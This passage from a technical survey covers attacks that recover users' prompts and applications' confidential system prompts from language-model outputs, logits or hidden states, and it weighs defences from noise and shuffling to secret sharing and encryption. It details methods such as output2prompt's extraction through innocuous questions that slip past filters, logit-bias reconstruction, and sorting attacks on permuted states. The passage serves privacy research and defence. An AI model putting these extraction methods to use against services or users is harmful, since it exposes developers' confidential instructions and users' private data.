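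The inverter was trained on prompts about films and books, built from a pool of templates, with age and gender in a fixed phrase. An inverter trained on general instructions did not work well. An attacker would therefore need a good idea of what the hidden prompts look like, as well as a way to intercept the logits.

### Recovering prompts from text alone

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, recovered prompts from the text of replies alone. Their method, output2prompt, gives a T5 model 64 different replies to the same hidden prompt. They trained it on 30,000 prompts, about 1/75 as many as the first method based on output probabilities needed. It recovered 21.1% of prompts exactly and had an F1 of 79.5.

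The table compares the three methods, whose inverters were all trained on general instructions to Llama-2-7B Chat. The three middle columns show exact matches on that model, and the last shows F1 for the same inverter on a different model, with no retraining. Nazir and colleagues used a 16-step version for the last column.

| Method | Attacker's information | General instructions | Programming tasks | Conversational requests | F1 on another model |
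|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | All probabilities, one step | 23.4% | 8.2% | 6.6% | 43.6 (Llama-2-13B) |
| Nazir and colleagues | Probabilities from 64 steps | 51.1% | 60.5% | 13.0% | 47.4 (Llama-2-13B), 37.7 (Mistral-7B) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Text of 64 replies | 21.1% | 16.9% | 1.2% | 61.0 (Mistral-7B) |

Attackers recover prompts much better from probabilities than from generated text when they can train an inverter on the target model's outputs, but text works better on an unfamiliar model. Nazir and colleagues suspect that their inverter relies on features peculiar to Llama-2. They also recovered fewer prompts from the newer Llama-3 Instruct (32.6% of general instructions and 5.1% of conversational requests). They suggest that Llama-3's more thorough safety training makes it less likely to repeat the prompt.

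An attacker often has only one reply, such as text posted online. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a method for this case in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*. It assumes that the attacker has the target model's weights. They propose that a model that turns prompts into replies also contains much of what is needed to turn replies back into prompts. They train an encoder to turn a reply into vectors, which the target model itself then turns into a prompt. The encoder first learns to give similar vectors to different replies to the same prompt, so that random differences in wording matter less.

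Averaged over eight datasets, this method recovered 10.4% of prompts exactly from a single reply, compared with 4.0% for a version of output2prompt that Ye and colleagues trained for the same test. It also needed only 20–30% as much training data to match output2prompt. Their results give limited support to the idea that the target model is an especially good decoder. When they used Qwen2 instead, exact matches barely changed, from 6.65% to 6.55% in that test. Most of the benefit may come from replacing T5's decoder with any capable language model.

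One intended setting is a form of split inference across several people's computers, where the owner of the last machine sees the reply but not the prompt. That person also receives hidden states and, with the model's weights, could recover the prompt from them far more accurately than from the reply.

System prompts are easier to attack in one respect, because the attacker can collect as many replies as they like. Zhang and colleagues gathered 64 short replies from four ordinary questions about what an application does, which a filter for suspicious requests would not catch. When they tested this on instructions that GPT-3.5 had written from descriptions of real applications, GPT-4o judged that 99% of the reconstructions would lead to similar behaviour. On the real instructions of 29 applications, the figure fell to 65.5%, and F1 fell from 73.8 to 37.6. The artificial instructions shared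 an author and a format, which the inverter could learn.

Using output probabilities improved the recovery of real application instructions only slightly. Without extra training, Nazir and colleagues' inverter reached an F1 of 34.1 on such instructions to Llama-2-7B Chat, compared with 32.2 for output2prompt, which uses only generated text. Some instructions also don't affect ordinary replies. For example, if a system prompt tells the model to change roles when a user types a secret keyword, replies to messages without the keyword cannot reveal it.

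### Telling recovery from a plausible guess

Different prompts can produce the same reply. "What is 1 + 1?" and "What is 3 − 1?" both produce "2", and no method can determine from that answer which one the user asked. Longer replies usually reveal the subject of the prompt but not its exact wording. From replies to "Who is the Japanese god of the sea?", output2prompt produced "What is the name of the Japanese god of the sea in Shinto?" A reconstruction this close would be enough to copy an application or learn a patient's concern, but not to recover a password, unless the reply repeated it.

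A poor reconstruction of a prompt can still score high on semantic similarity. On ShareGPT, a collection of real ChatGPT prompts, output2prompt recovered almost nothing exactly and had an F1 of 29.5, but its average similarity was 84.2 out of 100. In Morris, Zhao and colleagues' experiments on other prompts, GPT-3.5's guesses had an F1 of only 19 but a similarity of about 78, measured with the same embedding model. A similarity score in the eighties may therefore be only slightly higher than a poor guess would get.

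An attacker who has the output probabilities can check a guess at the prompt by running it through the model. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) did this with a search that uses the model's weights to adjust a trial prompt until the model's output matches the observed one. When they had the logits, no wrong prompt passed as a match. The search recovered 79.5% of random prompts of 1 to 10 tokens from a model with 33 million weights. On Qwen-2.5-3B, however, the recovery rate fell from 100% for one-token prompts to 2.9% for seven tokens and zero for ten.

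Generated text alone is a much weaker check on a guessed prompt than output probabilities, because a wrong prompt can produce the right reply. *Reverse Prompt Engineering* (2024) describes a method in which a language model proposes prompts and refines them, using only five replies and no training. Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, compared it with their own method, which uses a model trained on reversed text. That model predicts each previous token, so it can work backwards from a reply to its prompt. They gave each reconstructed prompt to the original model, Qwen3-0.6B, and compared the new reply with the old one.

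Prompts recovered by the two methods produced replies about equally similar to the originals, scoring 88.8 for *Reverse Prompt Engineering* and 88.1 for PTP. But the prompts from *Reverse Prompt Engineering* had almost none of the original wording, with a token score of 0.3 compared with 63.6 for PTP. Similar replies therefore don't show that a method has recovered the prompt the user typed, because a differently worded prompt can do the same job.

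PTP's advantage over output2prompt is less certain. Suhail and colleagues report a much higher F1 for PTP (63.6 versus 21.0) but a slightly lower ROUGE-L (67.0 versus 69.9). By the usual definitions, F1 cannot be lower than ROUGE-L, so their F1 must be stricter, perhaps counting only tokens in the right position. Their "exact" score of 64.8 is higher than their F1, so it cannot be the share of whole prompts recovered.

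### What a service can withhold

A service can make inversion harder by returning fewer probabilities. Skapars and colleagues measured how much this helps when the attacker has the model's weights. The table shows the share of prompts they recovered exactly from the 33-million-weight model. These prompts had only one to three random tokens, so the figures are mainly useful for comparing rows.

| Logits returned for each token | Reply of 1 token | Reply of 10 tokens | Reply of 100 tokens |
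|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 9.1% | 16.7% |
| Top 1 | 1.6% | 26.1% | 69.0% |
| Top 5 | 19.5% | 66.7% | 87.5% |
| Top 100 | 91.8% | 97.2% | 93.3% |
| All 50,257 | 99.9% | 98.0% | 94.1% |

Returning only the top five logits helps a great deal when the reply is one token long but very little when it is 100 tokens long. A limit on each token is therefore not enough if the service returns probabilities for a whole reply. (The bottom row falls slightly with length because the search gets harder, since a longer reply contains all the information in a shorter one.)

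Trained inverters seem to depend more on unlikely tokens. In a small test by Morris, Zhao and colleagues, F1 fell from 60.1 with all the probabilities to 39.2 with the top 1,000 and 17.3 with the top ten, although the top 1,000 tokens made up 98% of the total probability. Their inverter used only one step of the reply, so one trained on many steps might do better.

These limits do little if customers can rebuild the missing values. Nazir and colleagues note that removing logit bias blocks their attack. They report that by 2025 some services had deprecated the setting but others still offered it. OpenAI's service then offered both logit bias and the probability of the most likely token. Skapars and colleagues report that many chatbot services expose some logits. Providers can change these settings at any time, so a developer with a confidential system prompt should check the current documentation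 for the exact model they use.

Both restrictions affect legitimate users. Developers use probabilities to estimate how confident a model is, to rank possible answers and to decide when a person should check the result. They also use logit bias to ban words or limit answers to a fixed list. Researchers need probabilities to compare models. Skapars and colleagues show that probabilities can also help a company prove that its model did not write something.

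Rounding reduces the usefulness of the output less but also protects less. In Morris, Zhao and colleagues' tests, storing probabilities with 16 bits instead of 32 lowered F1 only from 61.3 to 60.1. Rounding each probability to two decimal places would have a larger effect, because nearly all of them would become zero, which is much the same as returning only the top few. Rounding the logarithms would keep far more information about unlikely tokens.

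If a model returns only text and always chooses the most likely token, repeated requests reveal nothing new, but an attacker can still recover some prompts. Skapars and colleagues did so in exactly this setting, which Morris and colleagues had earlier concluded was the only foolproof protection. This setting would also make replies less varied, which matters for creative writing.

Making the output more random does not solve the problem either. Ye and colleagues raised the temperature, which controls how often a model picks unlikely tokens, from 0.5 to 2.0. Exact matches fell only from 6.9% to 4.6%, and a temperature of 2.0 tends to produce erratic text that few people would accept. Adding noise inside the model's first layer worked better, but it lowered the quality of the model's replies by about 8%, as measured by BLEU.

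Rate limits can slow attacks that rebuild probabilities. If each value takes 16 requests, an attacker sending ten requests per second would need about 45 hours to rebuild all of GPT-3.5 Turbo's probabilities for one token. With Nazir and colleagues' compression, the attacker would need about two hours for one token and more than five days for 64 tokens. That delay might deter someone who wants many different prompts, but a system prompt can stay the same for months, and an attacker can spread requests over several accounts. Rate limits don't stop output2prompt, which needs only four questions.

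Developers can avoid most of the harm by keeping passwords, personal data and trade secrets out of system prompts. Zhang and colleagues recommend that nobody put confidential information in a prompt whose output will be public. This precaution does not reduce accuracy or speed, but it cannot protect user details that an application needs in the prompt to answer properly.

Summaries that a provider publishes about how people use its chatbot can also leak a user's details. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Anthropic's summary system and extracted the medical history from up to 65% of artificial medical chats. Anthropic reported that outside auditors could not identify any users of the real system, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that the audit did not adequately rule out their attack.

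## Disguising hidden states with noise, permutation and splitting

In split inference, the server can reconstruct the prompt from the phone's hidden states if it has the weights of the phone's layers. Several defences therefore change the states before they leave the phone. The server must still be able to compute a useful answer from the changed states without being able to work out what the user typed.

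These two aims conflict. Dong and colleagues point out that the later layers can work only if the states still carry the prompt's meaning, so no defence can remove all of it. A defence has to exploit some difference between the model and the attacker, such as information that the attacker needs but the model doesn't.

### How much noise an attack can tolerate

The simplest defence adds a random amount to every number in the hidden state. Nikolaou and colleagues proved how much of this noise their token-by-token attack, SipIt, can always tolerate. Suppose SipIt has recovered the earlier tokens and is testing candidates for the next one. Let h(v) be the state that candidate v would produce, and let Δ be the smallest distance between any two candidates' states.

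If the user typed v and the phone added noise e, the server sees h(v) + e. This is ‖e‖ away from the right candidate's state. The state of any wrong candidate v′ is at least Δ away from h(v), so its distance from what the server sees is at least

‖h(v′) − h(v)‖ − ‖e‖ ≥ Δ − ‖e‖.

If ‖e‖ is less than Δ/2, the right candidate is less than Δ/2 away and every wrong one is more than Δ/2 away, so SipIt picks the right token. It recovers the whole prompt if the noise stays below this limit at every position.

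When the noise is above the limit, the server is no longer guaranteed to recover the input, but it may still do so. In the earlier toy model, the candidates after "stop" have the states 1.3 ("stop"), 2.3 ("taking") and 4.3 ("lithium"). The closest two are 1 apart, so the limit is 0.5. If the user typed "taking" and the noise is −0.6, the server receives 1.7 and wrongly picks "stop". If the noise is +0.6, the server receives 2.9, which is still closest to "taking", so it picks the right word.

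Real hidden states have many more dimensions, so little of the noise lies in the direction of any one wrong candidate. A state in Qwen3-0.6B has 1,024 numbers. If the phone adds noise with a standard deviation of σ = 0.1 to each, the squares add up to about 1,024 × 0.01 = 10.24, so the noise vector is about 3.2 long. If the nearest wrong candidate is 2 away, the limit is 1. The noise is more than three times the limit, but the attacker picks the wrong candidate only if the noise moves the state more than 1 toward it. The noise in any single direction has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so that would take a move of ten standard deviations, which has a probability of about 10^−23.

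To make such mistakes common, σ would have to be close to 1, and the noise vector would then have a length of about 32. The server's layers receive all of that noise, including the part that doesn't confuse the attacker.

### Noise and deletion in practice

Fan and Wang tested random noise against ActInv, their attack that solves for all tokens at once. They also tested sparsification, which sets the smallest numbers in each state to zero. GPT-4o graded the model's answers from 0 to 4 on accuracy, completeness, relevance, clarity and style. The table shows the share of correct tokens in ActInv's reconstructions and the average grade, both for general questions. PriPert, in the last rows, is Fan and Wang's own defence.

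| Defence | Qwen3-0.6B: correct tokens | Qwen3-0.6B: answer grade | Falcon3-1B: correct tokens | Falcon3-1B: answer grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, 0.0001 | 99.8% | 3.16 | 96.4% | 2.47 |
| Noise, 0.01 | 99.4% | 3.07 | 95.8% | 2.15 |
| Noise, 0.1 | 94.5% | 2.64 | 95.6% | 1.98 |
| Noise, 1 | 3.6% | 0.54 | 78.7% | 0.53 |
| Smallest 50% set to zero | 92.9% | 2.36 | 94.3% | 0.89 |
| Smallest 70% set to zero | 69.6% | 1.84 | 88.4% | 0.49 |
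| Smallest 90% set to zero | 27.8% | 1.62 | 34.4% | 0.53 |
| PriPert, 30% set to zero | 59.9% | 3.11 | 82.9% | 2.28 |
| PriPert, 50% set to zero | 37.3% | 2.92 | 58.5% | 1.19 |
| PriPert, 90% set to zero | 3.5% | 2.34 | 7.1% | 0.48 |

Random noise ruined the answers before it protected the prompt. On Falcon3-1B, noise of 1 made the answers nearly worthless, but ActInv still recovered almost four in five prompt tokens. Fan and Wang call the noise settings variances in one place and magnitudes in another. If 0.1 is a variance, σ is about 0.32 and the noise vector on Qwen3-0.6B has a length of about 10, which makes ActInv's 94.5% a stronger result. On very short prompts to Qwen3-8B with noise of 0.1, the average of SipIt's token precision and recall was 90.6%, almost the same as ActInv's.

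The grades are rough. On Qwen3-0.6B, the accuracy grade rose from 2.05 to 2.49 as the noise grew a hundredfold, so differences of a few tenths may be due to chance. The average also hides how bad some answers were. When ordinary sparsification set 90% of the numbers to zero, the model wrote fluent text that was almost always wrong, scoring 3.43 for clarity but only 0.07 for accuracy.

Dong and colleagues tested four defences on the middle layer of Llama-3-8B, using mental-health questions. The attacker had no access to the model's weights and used the T5 translator developed by Dong and colleagues. They measured usefulness by the model's accuracy on MMLU, where random guessing scores 25%.

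- Rounding the model's weights to 8 or 4 bits hardly affected the attack, and only the 4-bit version lowered MMLU accuracy, slightly.
- Dropout, which sets randomly chosen numbers to zero and scales up the rest, brought MMLU close to guessing when it removed 70% or more. The reconstructions still had a semantic similarity above 70 out of 100.
- Noise on the token embeddings made little difference to either at σ = 0.005 or below. At 0.01, MMLU accuracy fell below 40% while the attack was almost unaffected. At 0.05 and above, the attack failed, but the model was also guessing.
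- Laplace noise, a standard way to achieve differential privacy, left the attack equally effective at ε = 5,000, where it had already cost the model a little accuracy.

At ε = 5,000, differential privacy gives no practical guarantee, and the real bound is probably even weaker. Dong and colleagues scale the noise to the largest possible change in a clipped value, which seems to account for only one number in the state. Each token's state has 4,096 numbers, so the combined ε would be about 20 million per token.

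### Choosing the direction of the noise

Most of a random noise vector lies in directions that don't confuse the attacker. PriPert instead searches for the changes to the hidden state that have the largest effect on a reconstruction. Suppose the phone's layers turn an embedding (a, b) into the state (2a, 0.1b). Adding 0.1 to the first number of the state shifts the attacker's estimate of a by 0.05, while adding 0.1 to the second shifts the estimate of b by 1, which is twenty times as much.

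In real models, the advantage within a single layer is smaller. Fan and Wang calculated how much each layer magnifies an error when an attacker works backwards through it. For the step that computes attention queries in Qwen3-0.6B, the factor was about 0.9 for random noise and 2.4 for noise in the worst direction for the attacker. Activation functions barely magnified errors in any direction. When Fan and Wang removed the activation functions, the model produced only meaningless characters.

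The default version of PriPert sets numbers to zero instead of adding noise, and uses gradients from the phone's layers to choose which ones. It does much better than ordinary sparsification in the table. On Qwen3-0.6B with half the numbers set to zero, it lowered ActInv's share of correct tokens from 92.9% to 37.3%, and the answers scored higher. It was less effective on the patients' messages to doctors, where ActInv still got 49.4% of the tokens right at the same setting. Fan and Wang suggest that medical terms are easier to recover because few other tokens have similar embeddings.

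On a powerful desktop graphics card, PriPert took 4.4 seconds per 1,000 tokens, compared with about 1 second for the simpler defences. A phone would be slower. Protecting only the most revealing tokens reduced the time to about 1.2 seconds, but the phone must then correctly identify those tokens.

Fan and Wang's proof for PriPert has two steps, and only the first holds. If a small change in an embedding changes the hidden state by at most C times as much, a change of size μ in the state must move the attacker's estimate by at least μ/C. This is sound for an attacker who exactly inverts the altered state. The second step concludes that a search for the nearest token must fail once the estimate is off by more than half the distance to the closest other token. This does not follow, because the error may point away from every other token, as it did when noise of +0.6 failed to hide "taking" in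 the toy model.

The proof also doesn't cover attackers who test real tokens, which may be PriPert's greatest weakness. PriPert leaves the numbers it doesn't set to zero unchanged. With 90% set to zero, a state in Qwen3-0.6B still has about 102 exact numbers, or roughly 1,600 bits, and identifying a token takes only about 17 bits. An attacker could run each candidate token through the phone's layers and compare the results with those exact numbers. Only the right token should match almost perfectly.

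PriPert's zeros still distort ActInv's comparison, although Fan and Wang argue that ActInv already adapts to them by comparing the directions of vectors. The cosine it uses divides by the length of the attacker's whole trial state, including the entries that PriPert sets to zero in the real one. Against three other attacks on Qwen3-8B, none of them a token-by-token search, PriPert cut the scores by about half or more compared with ordinary sparsification. Its protection has therefore been shown only experimentally, against particular attacks.

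In one of Fan and Wang's examples, the server could learn the question from the answer alone. The prompt asked why some people enjoy being scared by horror movies and roller coasters while others avoid them. With 90% of the numbers in the hidden states set to zero, ActInv returned gibberish, but the server's model still answered that some people enjoy these scares and others avoid them. The answer also shows that the altered states still contained the question in a form the server's layers could use.

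### Noise with a formal guarantee

A phone can also add noise to the token embeddings before any layer runs, under a weaker form of differential privacy called dχ-privacy. Li, Li and Yang (2026), in *HiddenEcho*, use this definition. A random procedure M satisfies it if, for any two inputs x and x′ and any set S of results,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^(η d(x, x′)) × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S],

where d is the distance between the inputs and η sets the strength of the protection. Ordinary differential privacy sets the same limit for every pair. Here the limit is tight for words with similar embeddings and loose for words with very different ones. The guarantee might make it hard to tell "lithium" from another psychiatric drug, while leaving it easy to tell that the patient named a psychiatric drug and not a garden plant. That would still give away much of the diagnosis.

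The noise grows as it passes through the server's layers, so it damages the answer more than its original size suggests. HiddenEcho has the server send some of its hidden states back to the user's device. A small network on the device combines them with the clean embeddings, which never left it, and computes the final result. At η = 100, this reduced the squared error in the last layer's states from 14.7 to 8.3.

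The next table shows results for Qwen2-1.5B on three tasks: recognizing paraphrases, judging the sentiment of financial news, and sorting BBC articles by topic. Task scores are AUC, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. The attacker replaced each noisy embedding with the token whose embedding was nearest.

| Task | η | Task score, noise alone | Task score, HiddenEcho | Tokens recovered |
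|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 100 | 0.551 | 0.660 | 1.2% |
| Paraphrases | 6,000 | 0.599 | 0.668 | 13.3% |
| Financial news | 100 | 0.596 | 0.857 | 1.2% |
| Financial news | 6,000 | 0.617 | 0.866 | 11.4% |
| BBC articles | 100 | 0.648 | 0.732 | 2.7% |
| BBC articles | 6,000 | 0.803 | 0.951 | 18.0% |

HiddenEcho improves the results without sending the server any more information about the prompt, at least once training is over. It also did better than Split-and-Denoise, an earlier system that trains its correction network in advance and scored between 0.51 and 0.63 at η = 100.

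The dχ-privacy guarantee holds against every attack, but it is weak at these settings. If two words' embeddings are 0.5 apart, η = 100 allows the probability of a given noisy output to differ between them by a factor of up to e^50, or about 5 × 10^21. The low recovery rates are therefore evidence only about one simple attack. An attacker who also used a language model to judge which words fit together would probably recover more.

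Training such a system gives the server a second source of information. The device compares its predictions with the correct labels and sends back gradients so that the server can adjust its part of the model. At the output of a classifier, the gradient is p − y, where p is the list of predicted probabilities and y is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. Only the correct label has a negative value, so this gradient reveals the label. In HiddenEcho, the gradient passes back through the device's correction network before the server sees it, which should make it harder to read. But that network also uses the clean embeddings, so the noise added to the transmitted embeddings does not hide what the gradients reveal. Li and colleagues acknowledge gradient inversion as a potential risk. Fan and Wang cite earlier work in which a dishonest server sent specially designed gradients to extract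 private data, an attack that the "honest but curious" assumption rules out.

### Shuffling the numbers

Noise damages the answer because the server can't remove it. Shuffling the numbers in a hidden state need not cause any damage. If π is a matrix that reorders the numbers in a vector x, its transpose πᵀ restores the order, so

(xπ)(πᵀW) = xW.

A server that holds the reordered weights πᵀW can work on the reordered vector xπ and get the same result as usual.

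Three systems published in 2024 rely on this idea. In STIP, the model's developer gives the server reordered weights and gives the user the matching permutation. PermLLM and Centaur do much of the computation on data split into secret shares, a cryptographic technique that is slow for steps such as softmax and normalization. For those steps, they reveal the real numbers in a shuffled order. The designers argued that nobody could find the right order by trial and error, because a state with 4,096 numbers has more than 10^13,000 possible orders. PermLLM has even more, since it shuffles each token's numbers separately and then shuffles the tokens.

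Thomas and colleagues defeated all three systems without searching for the original order of the numbers. Their attack runs each candidate token through the model, sorts the numbers in the resulting state from smallest to largest, and compares them with the sorted numbers from the shuffled state. Suppose the server sees (2, 3, −1), which sorts to (−1, 2, 3). If "lithium" would produce (3, −1, 2), which also sorts to (−1, 2, 3), and "insulin" would produce (3, 0, 1), which sorts to (0, 1, 3), the match is "lithium".

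Shuffling the tokens' hidden states fails because, with causal attention, each state depends only on its own token and the tokens before it. Only the first token's state depends on a single token, so the attacker finds the first token by trying every token as a one-token prompt and looking for a match among the shuffled states. The attacker then removes the matching state from the list, tries every possible second token after the first, and repeats the process for the remaining tokens.

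Thomas and colleagues attacked PermLLM's double shuffle and perfectly recovered between 99.0% and 99.9% of texts from Gemma-2-2B, depending on the layer, and between 97.6% and 98.9% from Llama-3.1-8B.

STIP and Centaur also hide the token embedding table from the server, so the server can't run candidate tokens directly. But many models use the same table, transposed, as their output matrix, and the server has a reordered copy of that matrix. For other models, Thomas and colleagues suggest that the server could collect embeddings from many users' requests, but it would still have to work out which token each one represents.

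The mathematical argument for the security of STIP and Centaur does not rule out reconstructing the input. It uses distance correlation, which measures how strongly two quantities are related. The argument is that, on average, a shuffled state has a lower distance correlation with the input than a single number computed as a random weighted sum of the input. The designers concluded that a shuffled state reveals less than one number would, and assumed that one number would reveal very little. But every hidden state in the toy model is a single number, and the attacker still recovered the whole prompt. Thomas and colleagues proved that a pair of variables can have a lower distance correlation than another pair and still be easier to reconstruct. The argument also considers one token at a time and ignores attention, which the attack depends on.

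Combining permutation with noise worked much better in their tests. The table shows results for Gemma-2-2B at the layer where the attack worked best. Usefulness is the protected model's score on a broad benchmark relative to the unprotected model's score.

| Change to the model | ROUGE-L without shuffling | ROUGE-L with double shuffle | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
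| Embedding noise, σ = 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 101.4% |
| Embedding noise, σ = 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 5.8% |
| A random vector before the prompt | 0.93 | 0.19 | 102.9% |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 0.88 | 0.71 | 92.2% |

Noise of 0.01 reduced the attack's score to almost nothing without measurably harming the model. Thomas and colleagues caution that a better attack might still succeed, and the effect of shuffling gives good reason to expect one. Shuffling only the tokens also brought the score down to 0.07, although with 50 tokens the attacker has at most 50 states to compare at each step instead of one. That small an increase shouldn't hide the text. The score probably fell because the attack matches one token to the wrong state and then bases every later guess on that mistake. An attacker who kept several possibilities open at each step might avoid this.

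*Hidden No More* (2025) reports a similar attack that works against various defences based on permutation and noise. Thomas and colleagues did not break a shuffle that moves any number to any position in any token's state. PermLLM uses such a shuffle for one type of step, but can't use it for softmax or normalization, which need each token's numbers to stay together.

### Dividing the prompt between machines

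Token-by-token attacks need the hidden states at consecutive positions. Cascade, the defence proposed in *Hidden No More*, therefore divides the prompt among several machines by token position. Someone running the machine that handles the first and fifth tokens of the patient's question can identify "Can", but must then guess the next four tokens together to check them against the fifth state. With a vocabulary of 128,000, there are about 3 × 10^20 combinations.

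The gaps have to be wide enough to make guessing the unknown tokens impractical. Using a language model, Thomas and colleagues found each token after about 100 guesses on average. At that rate, four unknown tokens would leave around 100 million combinations to try, and eight would leave about 10^16.

This protection fails if the machines share their hidden states, because together they have the state at every position, which is all the original attack needs. The user therefore has to trust the operators not to collude, and the protection would be lost if one company ran all the machines. The machines also have to exchange some information, because attention depends on earlier tokens, and that information could leak the input too.

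Even without collusion, if Cascade lets a machine see the ordinary hidden state for "lithium", a classifier like the one that Luo, Yu and Xiao trained might recover that word, the one the patient most needs to hide. *Hidden No More* supports Cascade with theoretical analysis and with tests against the paper's own attack and earlier ones, so its claim of security is about these attacks. It contrasts this kind of protection with slower cryptographic methods that are provably secure.

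### Disguising the model as well as the prompt

A newer approach, covariant obfuscation, changes the prompt and the model's weights together so that the changes cancel out. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation*, define it by the condition

f̃(φ_X(x), φ_Θ(θ)) ≈ φ_Y(f(x, θ)).

Here f is the model, x is the prompt, θ is the weights, and each φ is a secret disguise. Running the disguised model f̃ on the disguised prompt gives a disguised version of the normal answer, which the user can convert back.

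AloePri gives every token in the vocabulary a secret substitute. For example, "lithium" might become "carpet", and the client rearranges the model's embedding table so that "carpet" behaves as "lithium" normally would. The client sends the server a prompt written in substitutes, receives a reply in substitutes, and translates it back. Neither the question nor the answer appears on the server in readable form, which none of the split-inference defences achieve.

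If the original model is public, the server could work out the substitutions by comparing the two embedding tables. AloePri tries to prevent this by adding noise to the embedding table and the output matrix and by multiplying the weights throughout the model by secret matrices. These come in pairs P and Q with PQ = I, so (xP)(QW) = xW and each pair cancels out. Unlike a permutation, these matrices mix the numbers together, so sorting them no longer helps. Inverting a hidden state with the disguised model would also give the server only the substitutes, which it already has.

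On DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, which has 671 billion weights, AloePri reduced accuracy by 0% to 3.5% and ran about as fast as the unprotected model. Several published attacks recovered fewer than 5% of the tokens. In Lin and colleagues' tests, some earlier methods that disguise only the data reduced accuracy by more than 30% and still let attackers recover over half of the tokens.

The client must have the original weights and enough computing power to transform all of them, and the server needs a separate copy of the model for each secret. This could suit a hospital that rents machines to run an open-weight model, but it would not suit a patient with a phone or a provider that keeps its weights private.

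Lin and colleagues prove upper bounds on how much AloePri leaks, using a new variant of differential privacy. They say AloePri is meant to stop attackers with limited means in realistic conditions and does not guarantee protection against the strongest possible attacker. The substitutions stay the same from one prompt to the next, so a server that watches for long enough can count how often each substitute appears and compare the counts with ordinary English, where "the" and the comma are among the most common tokens. Lin and colleagues include this kind of attack among the threats they consider. A server that learned the real text of even one prompt, such as a standard form, could also read those words in every later prompt. The client could change the substitutions regularly, but each time it would have to transform the embedding table and output matrix again and send the new versions to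 the server. A server that kept the old versions might be able to match them with the new ones.

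## Computing on encrypted data and in protected hardware

Noise, shuffling and secret substitutions leave the server with altered values that a better attack might decode. Secret sharing and homomorphic encryption instead give it values that look random. Their security does not depend on how well existing attacks perform, but both methods are slow. Trusted execution environments run at close to normal speed, but the user has to trust the chip's maker.

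### Splitting numbers between servers

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a result together without showing each other their inputs. Systems for language models mostly use additive secret sharing, which splits every number into random parts.

Suppose a phone has to hide the number 7, and all arithmetic keeps only the last two digits. The phone sends a random number, 62, to server A and sends 45 to server B, because 62 + 45 = 107, which becomes 07. Whatever the secret is, each server receives a number that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 99. The phone splits a second secret, 5, into 91 and 14 in the same way.

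If both servers know the model's weights, each can compute a weighted sum of its own shares. Here the weights are 3 and 2, so the right answer is 3 × 7 + 2 × 5 = 31.

| | Server A | Server B | Total (last two digits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of 7 | 62 | 45 | 07 |
| Shares of 5 | 91 | 14 | 05 |
| 3 × first + 2 × second | 68 | 63 | 31 |

The servers exchange no messages, and only the phone adds 68 and 63. A linear layer consists entirely of weighted sums like this one, so computing it this way takes little more work than usual.

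Attention also multiplies secrets by each other, such as queries by keys. For this, the servers need shares of two random numbers, u and v, and of their product w, prepared in advance. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *PermLLM*, describe the procedure. The servers reveal x − u and y − v to each other, which gives away nothing about x and y because u and v are random. They then use

xy = (x − u)(y − v) + (x − u)v + u(y − v) + w.

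With x = 7, y = 5, u = 4 and v = 9, this gives −12 + 27 − 16 + 36 = 35. Each term is either public or a public multiple of a shared number, so each server can compute its share of the answer. For each such multiplication, the servers must exchange messages and use fresh random numbers.

Comparisons are much harder. Whether a secret is above 50 depends on both shares and on whether their sum passed 100, so neither server can compute any of the answer alone. Softmax usually starts by finding the largest score, then needs exponentials and a division. Normalization needs a square root and a division. Activation functions are curved, so the servers approximate them in pieces and must compare numbers secretly to choose the right piece.

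*GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) measured this overhead on a network that predicts how drugs bind to proteins. With everything kept secret, each prediction requires about 435,000 comparisons. Comparing numbers bit by bit took 1,727 rounds of messages and required each server to send 481 MB, and faster processors would not reduce either figure.

Function secret sharing cut them to 90 rounds and 41.5 MB. A dealer gives each server a single-use key in advance. The servers reveal the sum of the secret and a random mask, and each applies its key to that sum. This gives each server a share of the answer to a question such as "is the secret below 10?" without further messages.

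### Speed and trust

According to *From Models to Services* (2026), *PUMA* (2023) was the first test of this kind on a model with 7 billion weights. Its three servers took about five minutes per token. BumbleBee, which needs only the user and the provider, took about eight minutes per token on ordinary processors, according to *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026). *Comet* (2025) reports that Llama-2-7B took over an hour to produce 16 tokens from a 512-token prompt, and that communication took up more than 90% of that time.

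Zheng and colleagues reached about three seconds and 20 megabits per token, but by revealing shuffled values, which Thomas and colleagues later decoded.

*FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) processed a 64-token input to Llama-3.1-8B in 10.6 seconds while keeping the values hidden, using two servers with one graphics processor each. That time excludes preparation, and the run used up 160 GB of keys, which would take more than two minutes to send over a 10-gigabit connection. The much smaller GPT-2 took 1.07 seconds for 128 tokens, with 0.78 GB of traffic per server and 12 GB of keys.

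Greater distance between the servers also slows the computation. BERT-base, a small model that classifies text, took 1.1 seconds in the same tests. Ma and colleagues estimate that it would take 9.9 seconds over a connection with a 4-millisecond delay.

Their design assumes that both servers follow the procedure and never pool what they hold. If the servers added their shares together, they could read the prompt, so the design offers little protection when one company controls both. Users must trust the dealer just as much, because it knows the masks and could read the prompt with the help of either server. Ma and colleagues assume an idealised dealer and do not say who would play that role.

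### Arithmetic on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption needs only one server. The user encrypts the input, the server computes on the encrypted numbers, and only the user can decrypt the result.

In a toy version, the secret key is 101, and the user encrypts a number by adding a random multiple of 101. The number 7 might become 7 + 58 × 101 = 5,865, and 5 might become 5 + 23 × 101 = 2,328. The server adds these to get 8,193, or multiplies them to get 13,653,720. The user divides each result by 101 and gets remainders of 12 and 35, the sum and product of 7 and 5.

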